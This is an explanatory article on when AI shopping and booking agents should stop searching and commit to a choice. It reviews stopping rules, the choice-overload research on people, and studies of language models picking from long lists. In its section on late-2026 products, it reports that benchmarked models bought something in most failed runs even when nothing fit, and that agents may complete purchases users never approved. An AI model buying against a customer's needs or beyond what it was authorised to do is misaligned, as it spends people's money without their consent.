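# How AI agents should stop searching and settle on a choice

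## What does an agent decide when it stops searching?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps: it searches, opens web pages, fills in forms and sometimes pays. A delegated agent does this for a particular person, whom economists would call its principal. People often delegate choices, such as which flight, supplier, vacuum cleaner or hotel to pick, and for nearly all of these the web has more options than anyone would want to read about. At some point the agent has to stop looking and choose one. It may miss a better option if it stops early, but continuing takes time and money for listings that probably won't change its choice, and it may judge them less well as the list grows.

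Economists, statisticians and psychologists have studied the same problem for decades in job hunters, house buyers and shoppers, and have produced several conflicting rules for when to stop. Which rule suits an agent depends on the resources it needs to examine an option, how well it can tell a good option from a bad one, and what the person wanted, which is often the hardest of the three to find out.

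Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a quiet hotel near the station for under 150 a night, and a booking site returns 160 listings. The agent can check the price, though city tax may change it slightly, but it has to interpret "near" and "quiet". It can measure the walk from the station, but the traveller never said whether fifteen minutes is too far. The listings probably have no field for noise, so the agent has to infer it from reviews, the map and mentions of courtyard rooms. Streets around a station also tend to be loud, so a quieter hotel may mean a longer walk. The agent doesn't know how much extra walking the traveller would accept for a quiet night, and the traveller may not know until they see the alternatives.

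### Four decisions that look like one

The agent must decide how many hotels to fetch before it judges any of them. The option set is everything it could choose from, here the 160 listings. The consideration set is what it has in front of it and might examine or pick. If the site shows 25 hotels to a page and the agent reads only the first page, its consideration set is 25, and the site's ranking has already excluded the other 135. The option set itself may also be incomplete. Some retailers, including Amazon, have blocked outside shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). An agent may therefore have fewer options than the principal could have found by hand, and the principal is unlikely to notice unless the agent mentions it.

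The agent also decides how many options to examine closely. Reading 200 reviews for complaints about trams takes much more work than skimming a name and a price. Search cost is the money, computing, delay or user attention needed to examine one more option. Attention is easy to forget, but an agent uses some of it when it asks the user whether a twelve-minute walk is all right. Close reading reduces evaluation noise, which is the error in the agent's estimate of how good an option is for this user. An agent that has read only the hotel's description of itself as a peaceful retreat has a very noisy estimate of how well the traveller will sleep.

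Deciding when to commit is separate from deciding when to stop reading. An agent can finish reading and still wait, perhaps for a price to drop, or it can book with most of the list unread. When it should commit depends heavily on recall, the ability to go back and take an option seen earlier. Booking sites usually allow recall, so hotel 12 is still available after the agent has read about hotel 90, unless someone has taken the last room. A used-car seller who wants an answer tonight offers no recall, so an agent dealing with such sellers has to decide on each offer as it comes.

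Finally, the agent doesn't have to commit to a choice. It can offer the traveller three hotels to pick from, or report that nothing fits. The traveller said "book", but may still expect to see the hotel first.

In some research on shopping agents, the task ends with a list of candidates rather than a purchase. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real Amazon purchase histories. It covers people who want a particular product, people who want to compare alternatives within a category and people who are only browsing. In every case the agent returns a list of candidates, and a language model checks them against a list of the person's preferences. The agents fell well short. They had particular trouble taking account of prices and reviews, partly because they coped badly with page content that changes as it loads. The hotel agent would depend on both prices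 and reviews.

There is some evidence that deciding whether to buy and deciding what to buy are separate decisions in practice. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They then built a language-model double of each person and had it repeat the tasks. The doubles matched their humans well on whether to buy, with an agreement score of 0.9 where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The agreement score can be high simply because most people end up buying something, and Amazon sells so many near-identical monitors that a different pick need not be a worse one. Even so, the doubles evidently had not learned to predict which product their humans would choose.

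### Four rules for stopping

Exhaustive comparison means examining every option before choosing the one that scores best. The agent opens all 160 listings, reads their reviews, scores each listing for quiet, distance and price, and books the winner. Single-pass selection takes less work and looks much the same from outside. The agent puts all 160 listings into one prompt and asks the model for one answer, so it is unclear whether the model compared all 160.

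Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop searching, given the expected benefit of searching further and the resources it would use. Under this rule, the agent keeps opening listings only while the expected improvement on the best hotel so far is worth more than the resources needed to open another. The reservation value is the hotel value at which the expected improvement from opening one more listing equals the value of the resources used. If the best hotel so far beats that value, the agent books it without opening the remaining listings.

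Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a standard fixed in advance, called the aspiration level. For the hotel, the standard might be a price under 150, a walk of ten minutes or less, and no more than one complaint about noise in the last twenty reviews. If hotel 9 passes, the agent books it and never opens the remaining 151. This is quick and easy to explain to the traveller afterwards. But the traveller supplied only the price limit, so the agent has to invent the other two thresholds or ask for them. An agent can also choose early without any standard. First-proposal bias is the tendency to accept the first offer received, whatever its quality, and anyone who sees only the booking could mistake it for satisficing.

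Staged filtering narrows a long list in rounds, by rules or by small comparisons, before a final choice. The agent might remove every hotel that is priced at 150 or more or is over a kilometre from the station, compare the rest ten at a time, and read reviews closely only for the winner of each group. This saves the most detailed checks for a few hotels. However, the early rounds can remove good options. The agent would reject a very quiet hotel 1.1 kilometres away before reading any of its reviews, even if the traveller would happily have walked the extra minute or two.

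An agent can combine these rules. For example, it can filter by price and distance and then satisfice among the remaining options, which is probably close to what many people do on a booking site.

### Cheap reading, uncertain judging

The main reason for a person to stop searching early is to save time. At three minutes a listing, reading about 160 hotels takes eight hours, which is too long to spend choosing a two-night stay. An agent can read the same text in minutes. If the effort of searching were the only reason to stop early, an agent could read every listing and take the best, and the old theory would be of little use to it.

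Making reading easier does not reduce evaluation noise. Suppose all 160 hotels are equally quiet and the agent's estimates are off by random amounts. The hotel with the top score is then the one the agent overrated most, and the overrating is likely to be larger on a longer list. This alone does not make the booking worse, but it makes a long search look more productive than it was. The booking suffers if the noise grows with the list, and tests of language models on long lists suggest that it does. One symptom is early-option dominance, a model's growing tendency to pick options near the start as lists lengthen.

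So an agent's limits may lie more in judging options than in reading them, which is why findings about people do not carry over directly. The best-known example is choice overload, the hypothesis that more options can make people less likely to choose or less satisfied with their choice. Researchers dispute how far it holds even for people. A model that picks badly from 160 hotels may fail for different reasons than a tired traveller does, so a remedy for one may not help the other.

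### What shopping and booking agents did in late 2026

Products on the market divide the four decisions between agent and user in different ways. For example, the agent described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) only recommends. It asks about budget, who the item is for and which features matter. It then searches for a few minutes, showing products as it goes, and the user can mark them "Not interested" or "More like this". It finishes with a buyer's guide to the top products and their trade-offs, and the user clicks through to a retailer to buy.

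OpenAI described the length of that search in minutes but did not say how many products the tool examines. It scores the results by the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements. This is a satisficer's measure, because a vacuum cleaner that meets every requirement counts in full even if a better one appears two pages later.

Buying has gone less smoothly. OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on November 13, describes its next attempt, a wallet that lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay for things. At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. The user still reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase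 with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The person therefore formally commits to the purchase, but a traveller who approves one hotel on a payment screen has not compared it with the other 159, and the agent has made every decision before that approval. OpenAI expects to loosen this approval step eventually by letting users delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

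Google's products differ in how much of the decision they leave to software. Its conversational search, AI Mode, has offered hotel booking in the United States since August 2026, but the user chooses the room and pays with Google Pay, according to Sood (2026) in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*. In *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, Rijo (2026) counted ten booking partners at launch. "Buy for Me" leaves more to the software, automatically completing the purchase once a product the user is tracking meets preset conditions on price and brand, according to Chen (2026) in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*. This is satisficing with an aspiration level that the user sets. It works because software can check a price and a brand, but the user could not set a condition such as "quiet".

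Google's Gemini assistant can also telephone businesses in most US states, a feature Rijo (2026) covered in November in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. For the hotel, this could matter more than another hundred listings, since calling the front desk is one of the few ways to learn which rooms face the street.

Visa (2026) tested how well the models underneath such products handle these decisions. It gave 22 models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping challenges, such as helping a customer choose a television. The customers did not state most of their needs, and a run passed only if the model uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision to buy or not to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Asking questions was associated with success. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged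 a 70.2% pass rate, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a model had to uncover every requirement to pass.

The models were also inconsistent. Each model attempted every scenario three times, and it passed all three attempts only 34.2% of the time. If each model had either always passed or always failed a given scenario, that figure would have equaled the overall pass rate of 57.2%.

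A model should decline to buy when nothing on offer fits, but in 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, it chose to buy anyway. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because the test also fails a model that picks well without asking enough questions. Visa's benchmark tests models in conversation and does not yet cover checkout or payment, so the figures cover only the decision to buy.

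Shoppers seem more willing to let an agent compare options than commit to one for them. In another Visa survey, 58% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent comparing prices and 38% with one completing a purchase, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa* report. Six in ten would not let an agent spend any amount without approval. An agent that completes a booking because the user typed "book" may go further than most such users want.

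## Do people choose worse when they have more options?

An agent that leaves the final choice to the traveller has to decide how many hotels to show. The common advice to show only a few is based on the choice overload hypothesis, which researchers have debated since 2000.

The choice overload hypothesis conflicts with standard economic theory, in which extra options cannot make anyone worse off. A traveller who likes one hotel can still book it after the site adds a hundred more. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) points out that limited attention does not easily explain overload either, since a person with too much to read could just read less. Theories that predict overload usually add another factor, such as fear of regret or a dislike of deciding.

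It is also unclear what counts as choosing worse. Most experimenters measure whether people choose anything at all, or how satisfied they are afterwards. A shopper who leaves without jam hasn't obviously made a mistake. Experimenters rarely check whether someone picked a worse option, because with jam or chocolate only the eater can judge.

### The jam table

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the experiments that revived the idea. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who came over a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people. But 30% of those who stopped at the small display went on to buy a jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one, as Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) recount in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*

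Those percentages leave out people who walked past without stopping, which could distort the comparison because a bigger display may draw in people who only want a free taste. Dean and colleagues therefore prefer the share of all passers-by who bought, which was about 12% with 6 jams and 2% with 24. This reduces the gap from tenfold to sixfold, which is still very large for a change in the number of jams on display.

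Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 48% of those with 6 took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those with 30. In a third experiment, which came closer to measuring quality, people who picked an essay topic from a longer list wrote worse essays.

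Iyengar and Lepper deliberately used exotic products, because someone who already loves strawberry jam will look for strawberry and ignore everything else, so a larger selection doesn't make the choice harder for them. The traveller is somewhere in between, since they may never have heard of any of the 160 hotels but know roughly what they want.

Researchers soon found similar effects. In an experiment by Shah and Wolford, about 70% of people were willing to buy a pen when they had 8 to 14 to choose from, but 33% were when they had 16 to 20. Iyengar and two colleagues found that employees were less likely to join a company pension scheme when the company offered more plans. The pension result is only a correlation, and companies that offer many plans may differ from the rest in other ways.

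### Trying to repeat it

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale supermarket in Germany with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original analysis. He found practically no difference between 6 jams and 24. He also found no overload when he used jelly beans in place of chocolates. Greifeneder gave 80 people exotic chocolates in a laboratory, and the size of the selection again made no difference.

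All three replications differed slightly from the originals, and German shoppers may not behave like American ones. But if such small differences can eliminate a tenfold drop in sales, we can't expect every long list to cause overload.

The same researchers then looked for conditions that produce the effect. *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2009) reports these experiments, which had 598 participants in all. In the first, 80 students in Berlin chose between 30 euros in cash and a 40-euro coupon for a restaurant from a list. The short list held the five restaurants that earlier participants had liked most within each cuisine, which should have made overload easier to find. Even so, 35% chose the coupon when the list had 30 restaurants, compared with 30% when it had 5.

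Next they gave people a small sum, a euro in Germany or a dollar in the United States, and asked whether they wanted to keep it or donate it to a charity on a list. Longer lists did not make people less likely to donate. Among the Americans, 81% donated when they saw 5 charities and 87% when they saw 40 or 79. A charity's position on the list had little to do with how many donations it received, so people were not reading only the top of the long lists.

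A final charity experiment, in which donors had to write down why they had chosen that organisation and not another, had a different result. With 5 charities on the list, 88% of people donated, compared with 72% with 40 charities and 74% with 80. The explanations also grew longer, from an average of 74 characters with 5 charities to about 100 with the longer lists. On a longer list, a reason like "they protect forests" may no longer single out one charity.

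This is the only condition in the 2009 experiments that produced overload, and the evidence for it is thin. The reported p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, neither long list differs significantly from the short one. The researchers also never compared people who had to justify their choice with people who did not within a single experiment. Participants in this experiment donated money they had already earned, while those in the earlier ones donated a coin or note they had just been handed, so the need to justify was not the only difference. Scheibehenne and colleagues themselves advise caution. Still, the idea is plausible, and it would apply to a traveller who has to defend the booking to an employer, or to anyone choosing for another person.

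The last experiment, on classical music, shows that people cope with a long list by cutting it down to a manageable size on their own. Each of 167 participants in Berlin and Bloomington, Indiana, chose one CD from a set of 6 and another from a set of 30. They opened the details of about half the CDs in the larger set and seriously considered only five (in Berlin) or eight (in Bloomington).

Overall, participants were about as satisfied with the CD from the large set as with the one from the small set. On a combined measure of satisfaction, regret and willingness to pay, 46 people did worse with the large set and 58 did better. The researchers could not predict who would do worse, even from scores on a scale for "maximizers", people who insist on finding the best, and the split may be due to chance.

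### What the average hides

By 2010 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues gathered 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The short lists averaged 7 options and the long ones 34. The researchers expressed each result as the difference between the short-list and long-list groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating overload. On this scale, the effect was 0.77 in the original jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study, both large.

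The average effect across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.12, so in the typical experiment a longer list did neither harm nor good. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured striking results. The size of the long list made no detectable difference within the range researchers tried, so the data don't support a rule that overload starts at a particular number of options, such as ten.

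An average near zero can mean that long lists rarely matter, or that they hurt some people and help others. The individual results varied more than chance alone would explain. People who had to choose a chocolate in a hurry showed an effect of 1.21. People eating jelly beans from a neatly organised display ate more when there were more flavours, an effect of 1.89 in the other direction. Both figures come from groups of about 20 people. When the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and most of the excess variation disappeared.

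Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected that such an average combines results that should be kept separate. For example, in one of his own experiments, Chernev offered people either 4 or 16 chocolates. Those without a clear ideal in mind showed overload, with an effect of 0.72, while those with one preferred the larger selection, with an effect of -0.36. The average of the two effects, 0.18, describes neither group.

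Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) answered in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. By their account, they had originally left such conditions out and added them only because the journal's reviewers, including one of the three critics, asked for them. They repeated the analysis without people who had prior preferences or faced time pressure, and the average effect size was 0.04. When they also dropped all their own studies, it rose to 0.14, with an interval that still included zero.

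They also argued, more convincingly, that participants in 58 of the 63 conditions had no strong preferences to begin with, so if a lack of preferences were enough to cause overload, the overall average should have shown it clearly. People do seem to welcome a long list more when they have a favourite, but it doesn't follow that everyone without one will struggle.

### Four conditions that make overload more likely

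The critics, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, later published their own meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015). They pooled 99 observations of 7,202 people and identified four conditions under which longer lists do more harm. After accounting for these conditions, they found that list length had a significant overall effect.

Many options are more likely to overload people when the task itself is difficult, and time pressure is the clearest example. A traveller choosing from 40 hotels while boarding a train is more likely to give up than one at home with a free evening. In the experiment where some people had to choose chocolates in a hurry, those who could take their time showed almost no overload.

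Another factor is the complexity of the set, meaning how hard the options are to compare. Forty hotels that differ only in price are easy to rank, but ranking them is harder if some have a courtyard room and others a shorter walk, or some have a good breakfast and others free cancellation. Each new hotel may add a new trade-off.

Preference uncertainty is how unsure the chooser is about what they want. A traveller who doesn't know how much extra walking they would accept for a quiet night can't settle that trade-off, however clear the listings are. In a coffee experiment by Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar, people unfamiliar with the products were less satisfied when they chose from 50 coffees than from 5. The number of coffees had almost no effect on the satisfaction of people who knew what they liked.

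The fourth condition is the chooser's goal. Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people mainly wanted to minimize effort. People who hand the search to an agent presumably have that goal, though someone who enjoys reading about hotels may be glad to see 40 of them.

The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to. The first shows that list length alone predicts very little across the experiments researchers have run. The second shows that it predicts more once you know the circumstances. Neither supports a fixed limit on the number of options, but an agent can use the second to judge when a long list is risky. The hotel search has several of the risky features, including awkward trade-offs and a traveller who is unsure about at least one of them.

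Shortening the list isn't the only way to deal with that. Mogilner and her colleagues found that a larger selection lowered satisfaction only when it wasn't sorted into categories. In an experiment by Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, people choosing among 30 pencils were less satisfied than people choosing among 6 when the descriptions covered six attributes, but not when they covered one. Both studies were small. If their results hold up, an agent that groups twelve hotels into "quietest" and "closest" and gives two facts about each might do as well as one that cuts the list to four and gives a full page on each.

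### How far to trust the published record

Both meta-analyses depend on what researchers chose to report. If journals mostly accept significant results, the published effects will be too large, and statisticians cannot add back studies that nobody wrote up. To deal with this problem, the inventors of a method called p-curve applied it in 2014 to the data from the 2010 meta-analysis. P-curve uses only the significant results and measures how far their p-values fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. Many of the p-values should be far below 0.05 if the effect is real, but they should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect.

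One analysis separated the studies in which more choice looked bad from those in which it looked good. Where more choice looked bad, only two of the 13 significant results had p-values below 0.01. That is roughly what we would expect if there were no effect, because significant p-values would then be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The estimated effect in these studies was about -0.07, effectively zero. Where more choice looked good, four of the seven significant results had p-values below 0.01, which suggests a real effect.

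However, the estimate for the bad side was too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects in either direction. The inventors concluded that researchers did not yet know whether choice overload reliably occurs. They recommended large, direct repetitions of the original experiments over more studies of what strengthens or weakens the effect.

*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) has since examined p-curve's significance tests and recommended that nobody use them. In one example, three studies have test statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and the current version of the main p-curve test indicates that together they contain real evidence (p = 0.048). Rounding the last figure to 1.96 reverses that conclusion (p = 0.198), because the test treats a result that barely reaches significance as strong enough evidence against an effect to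 cancel two very convincing studies. The paper also shows that strengthening the evidence in a single study can change the test's conclusion from positive to negative.

This does not directly overturn the -0.07 estimate, which comes from a related method for estimating the size of an effect. Morey and Davis-Stober mention that method only in passing and refer readers to a 2016 paper by McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen for criticism of it. Böckenholt also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis that found overload. But the estimate is based on 13 results and has a wide margin, so it is not strong evidence that overload is absent, though it is better evidence that the effects reported in the early studies were too large.

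### Is the usual test too easy to pass?

Almost every experiment on whether people choose at all compares the share of people who choose from a long list with the share who choose from a short one. Researchers report overload if the share is lower for the long list, and no overload if the shares are equal. Dean and colleagues think equal shares are the wrong baseline, because a longer list is more likely to contain something people like, so without overload more people should choose from it.

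They illustrate this with the jam table. Suppose a shopper has the same chance, *p*, of liking each jam enough to buy it, and liking one jam doesn't affect the chance of liking another. The chance that the shopper likes none of 6 jams enough to buy is (1 - *p*)^6. If 12% of shoppers buy from the table of 6, this equals 0.88, so *p* is about 2.1%. With 24 jams, the chance of liking at least one that much is then 1 - 0.979^24, or about 40%. By this reasoning, a store that sells to 12% of shoppers from each table has lost most of the buyers that the larger selection should have brought in. A replication that finds no difference between 6 jams and 24 would therefore still be a sign of overload.

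The weak point is the assumption that a shopper's tastes for different jams are independent. Some shoppers want jam that day and most don't. In the extreme case, 12% would buy any decent jam and 88% would buy none, so 12% should buy from either table. Real shoppers probably fall somewhere between this case and independence, so the expected figure for 24 jams lies between 12% and about 40%, and nobody knows where. This problem can't be solved with only two list lengths to compare, and Dean and colleagues accept that their own test then reduces to the usual one.

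Researchers don't need the assumption if they compare more lists. Suppose 20% of visitors to the traveller's booking site book when it offers only hotel A, only B or only C, and 40% book when it offers any two of them. Since 20% and 20% add up to 40%, the people who would book one hotel when it is offered alone must be different from those who would book another. At least 60% should therefore book when the site offers all three. If only 50% do, some people who would have booked from a shorter list have left without booking. Researchers making the usual comparison would still count the longer list as a success, because 50% is higher than the rate for any shorter list.

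They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the choices of 1,832. To apply the idea, they needed options whose value they could measure, so they made each option a sum written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", worth 50 cents a point. A default worth 7 points was always at the top of the screen, already selected and written as a plain number. Of the 12 other options, two were worth more than the default (8 and 10 points), one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Everyone chose once from the full list and nine times from short lists with one or two options besides the default.

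People kept the default more often when they saw all 12 alternatives than on any of the 23 short lists that contained something better. For example, about 10% kept it when the only alternative was the 10-point option, compared with 22.3% on the full list. The usual comparison favors the full list because it uses the average across all short lists, which was 70.7%. But most of those lists contained nothing better than the default, so keeping it was the right choice.

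The gap between the full list and the best of the short ones is far too large to be due to chance, even after a strict correction for 78 comparisons. Yet a researcher who picked one short list at random would have found significant overload only 19% of the time. The choice of short list may also explain why earlier studies disagreed so much, since most compared a long list with a single short one.

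Unlike the jam study, this experiment shows people choosing worse, because they gave up money. If anything, Dean and colleagues undercounted the mistakes, since they looked only at who kept the default and not at who took 8 points when 10 were available or picked something worth less than 7.

These people may not have been overwhelmed. The best option paid $1.50 more than the default, but the researchers paid out on only one of the ten choices, so finding it was worth 15 cents on average. Someone who worked through four sums, found nothing above 7 and went back to the default may have sensibly decided that the remaining arithmetic was not worth the trouble. Dean and colleagues cite a model of step-by-step search that can produce this kind of behaviour. People would still earn less when the list was long, but the cause would be the effort of searching, and an agent that did the sums for them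 would remove it.

People also seemed to choose the default too often when there were just two alternatives, judging by what they chose when there was only one. The researchers had expected lists that short to be harmless. Either overload can begin with the second alternative, or the theory behind the comparison does not describe how people handle sums written in words. That theory assumes everyone has a fixed ranking and always picks the top item available. Dean and colleagues allow for the possibility that it does not apply here.

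The researchers had also designed the task to be hard, to give overload a good chance of appearing. When they ran their tests on another team's data, in which people chose among up to six lotteries, they found no overload. The default in that data was obviously worse than the lotteries, which may have made it easy to reject.

### Too few options

People can also be unhappy because they have too little choice. The wiki chapter *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) reports that Reutskaja and colleagues surveyed people in six countries and found that feeling they had too few options predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling they had too many. The survey doesn't show which causes which, since people who dislike what they ended up with may blame the selection afterwards. But it is evidence against assuming that a shorter list is the safe choice. A traveller who gets three hotels from an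 agent may well wonder what happened to the other 157, and if none of the three feels right, they may start the search again by hand.

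## How well do language models pick from long lists?

A language model doesn't get tired reading hotel listings, so one option is to give it all 160 at once and ask for the best one. This single-pass selection is hard to test on hotels, because nobody knows which one would suit the traveller best. Researchers mostly use tasks with one right answer instead, and count how often the model still picks it as they add wrong options.

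### One right answer among 160

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and a numbered list of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options, and asked for the number of the only correct one. In the HotpotQA task, the model had to find the passage that helps to answer a question. In the MIMIC task, it had to pick a hospital patient's diagnosis. Other tasks included matching passages to web searches, sorting scientific papers and Amazon products into categories, and answering exam questions.

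Most of the models were fairly small and free for anyone to download, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. Accuracy fell on every task as the lists grew, though by very different amounts. The table gives some of the accuracy percentages.

| Task | Model | 5 options | 160 options | 640 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Phi-4-mini | 88.0 | 28.7 | not tested |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 | 62.2 | not tested |
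| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B | 99.3 | 91.2 | not tested |
| Diagnosis | Phi-4-mini | 85.0 | 9.0 | about 0 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.4 | 98.5 | 77.5 | 49.0 |

The HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions, with a margin of error of at most about three points. The diagnosis figures are less precise because they come from only 200 cases. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the GPT-6 series has since replaced, did much better than the downloadable models, which all scored about 9% or less with 640 options. Still, its misses rose from almost none to half.

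### More options, more chances to go wrong

Accuracy should fall somewhat as a list gets longer, because each added option is another chance to prefer something wrong. Suppose each wrong option independently has the same chance, *q*, of looking better to the model than the right one. Llama-3.1-8B was right 95.3% of the time against four wrong options, so (1 - *q*)^4 = 0.953 and *q* is about 1.2%. Against 159 wrong options, its accuracy would then be (1 - *q*)^159, or about 15%.

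In fact it was right 62.2% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 predicts 55% at 160 options and 9% at 640, but it scored 77.5% and 49.0%. The models probably did considerably better than predicted because questions differ in difficulty. The calculation treats each wrong option as an independent chance of error, which is as extreme an assumption here as it was for the jam buyers. If a patient's notes describe a broken hip in detail, a model may be no more likely to make a mistake with 159 other diagnoses on the list than with four.

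The calculation is crude, but it means that accuracy could fall on longer lists even if the model judges each option just as well, because it has more chances to make the same small errors. To find out whether something else also goes wrong, we need to know what changes in the task as the list grows.

### Is the prompt too long?

Longer prompts seem to explain only a small part of the losses in the table. Language models often do worse when a prompt contains more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To test this effect alone, Lin and colleagues kept the list the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B hardly changed, and Phi-4-mini improved by an average of 6 points. On diagnosis, the three models lost between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average, which is small compared with the losses in the table.

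This control could be stricter. The padding was a few repeated sentences saying they were irrelevant to the question, and a model can probably ignore those more easily than 155 plausible diagnoses. The padding was also shorter than the longest lists, since 160 diagnoses take up about 18,600 tokens. The task of classifying scientific papers gives better evidence, because accuracy fell there too, even though all 160 categories take up only about 1,400 tokens.

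In other tasks, longer inputs can hurt performance even when models can retrieve everything they need from them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found drops of 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. A prompt with 200 reviews for each of 160 hotels would be many times longer than anything Lin and colleagues tested, so the hotel agent could have this problem too.

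For lists of moderate length, though, the similarity of the options seems to matter more. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake among as many as 100. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length and ran each one 1,000 times per length. When the other sentences were all simple, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right almost every time with 4 options and 99.0% of the time with 100. When they included more complicated sentences, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 85.7%. The accuracy of EXAONE-4.0, a Korean model, fell from 99.8% to 71.4% on the simple lists and from 81.2% to 14.0% on the harder ones.

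Padding of a few thousand tokens made little difference to the Gemini models in that test, but the Korean model HyperCLOVA X Think became much less accurate when the padding was in English.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests of Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI. Jev reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in about 0.2 seconds, without writing any text. It made no mistakes when it had to find one user's access code among 64 candidates in up to 20,000 tokens of text. But its accuracy was only 53% to 80% when it had to combine sixteen updates about one user from a log that also covered other users.

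The other users' records caused the errors. Jev answered every question correctly once the researchers deleted those records. In another version, the researchers grouped the user's own updates at the end of the log, which left accuracy at 64%. Replacing the other users' records with essays of the same length then raised accuracy to 99%.

The hotel agent has to look up some facts and infer others. Checking whether hotel 112 offers free cancellation is a lookup, and a long list may do little harm there. But to judge how quiet the hotel is, the agent has to combine a dozen remarks from different reviews, while the prompt also contains hundreds of similar remarks about other hotels.

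### The shrinking score gap

Lin and colleagues also measured how close each decision was. They scored each option using the probability that the model would answer with that option's number, then subtracted the highest score among the wrong options from the right option's score. A large positive difference means the right option won clearly, and a negative difference means a wrong option scored higher.

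The average gap shrank as the lists grew. On HotpotQA, the gap adjusted for answer length fell from 1.97 with 5 options to 0.80 with 160 for Qwen3-30B, and from 0.57 to -0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B. The right answer's score fell steeply while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly level, so Lin and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the model's falling confidence in the right answer.

This interpretation is open to doubt. Probabilities have to add up to one, so each new option takes a share from those already on the list, including the right answer. The best wrong option loses a share too, but it is now the best of 159 rather than 4, which pushes its score back up. The right answer's score could therefore fall while the best wrong option's stays level, even if the model rated each option the same as before. The gap between the two scores is a useful measure of how close the decision has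 become, but we can't infer the cause from it.

### Options near the start win

The models favored options near the beginning of the list. With 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its picks from the first 32, Phi-4-mini made 69%, and Qwen3-30B made 46%, where an even spread would be 20%. Having more chances to go wrong would not alone explain this, because the researchers spread the right answers evenly, so the picks should have come from all over the list. This early-option dominance became stronger as the lists grew.

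Models may favour early options because those options have low numbers. Lin and colleagues tested this by numbering the lists backwards, so that the first option had the highest number. The models still favoured options near the start.

Results from two models count against another possible explanation, that models overlook the end of a list because they give it little attention. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the text contributes when a model produces its next word. On lists of 80 passages, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to later options, but both still picked mainly from the front.

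The most informative experiment varied the position of the right answer. The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B a list without the right answer, to find which wrong option it ranked highest. Then they inserted the right answer at different points and changed nothing else. The later the right answer appeared, the less probability the model gave it and the more often the model still chose the wrong option it had ranked highest before. Other models behaved in much the same way, though the stronger ones sometimes did slightly better again when the right answer came last.

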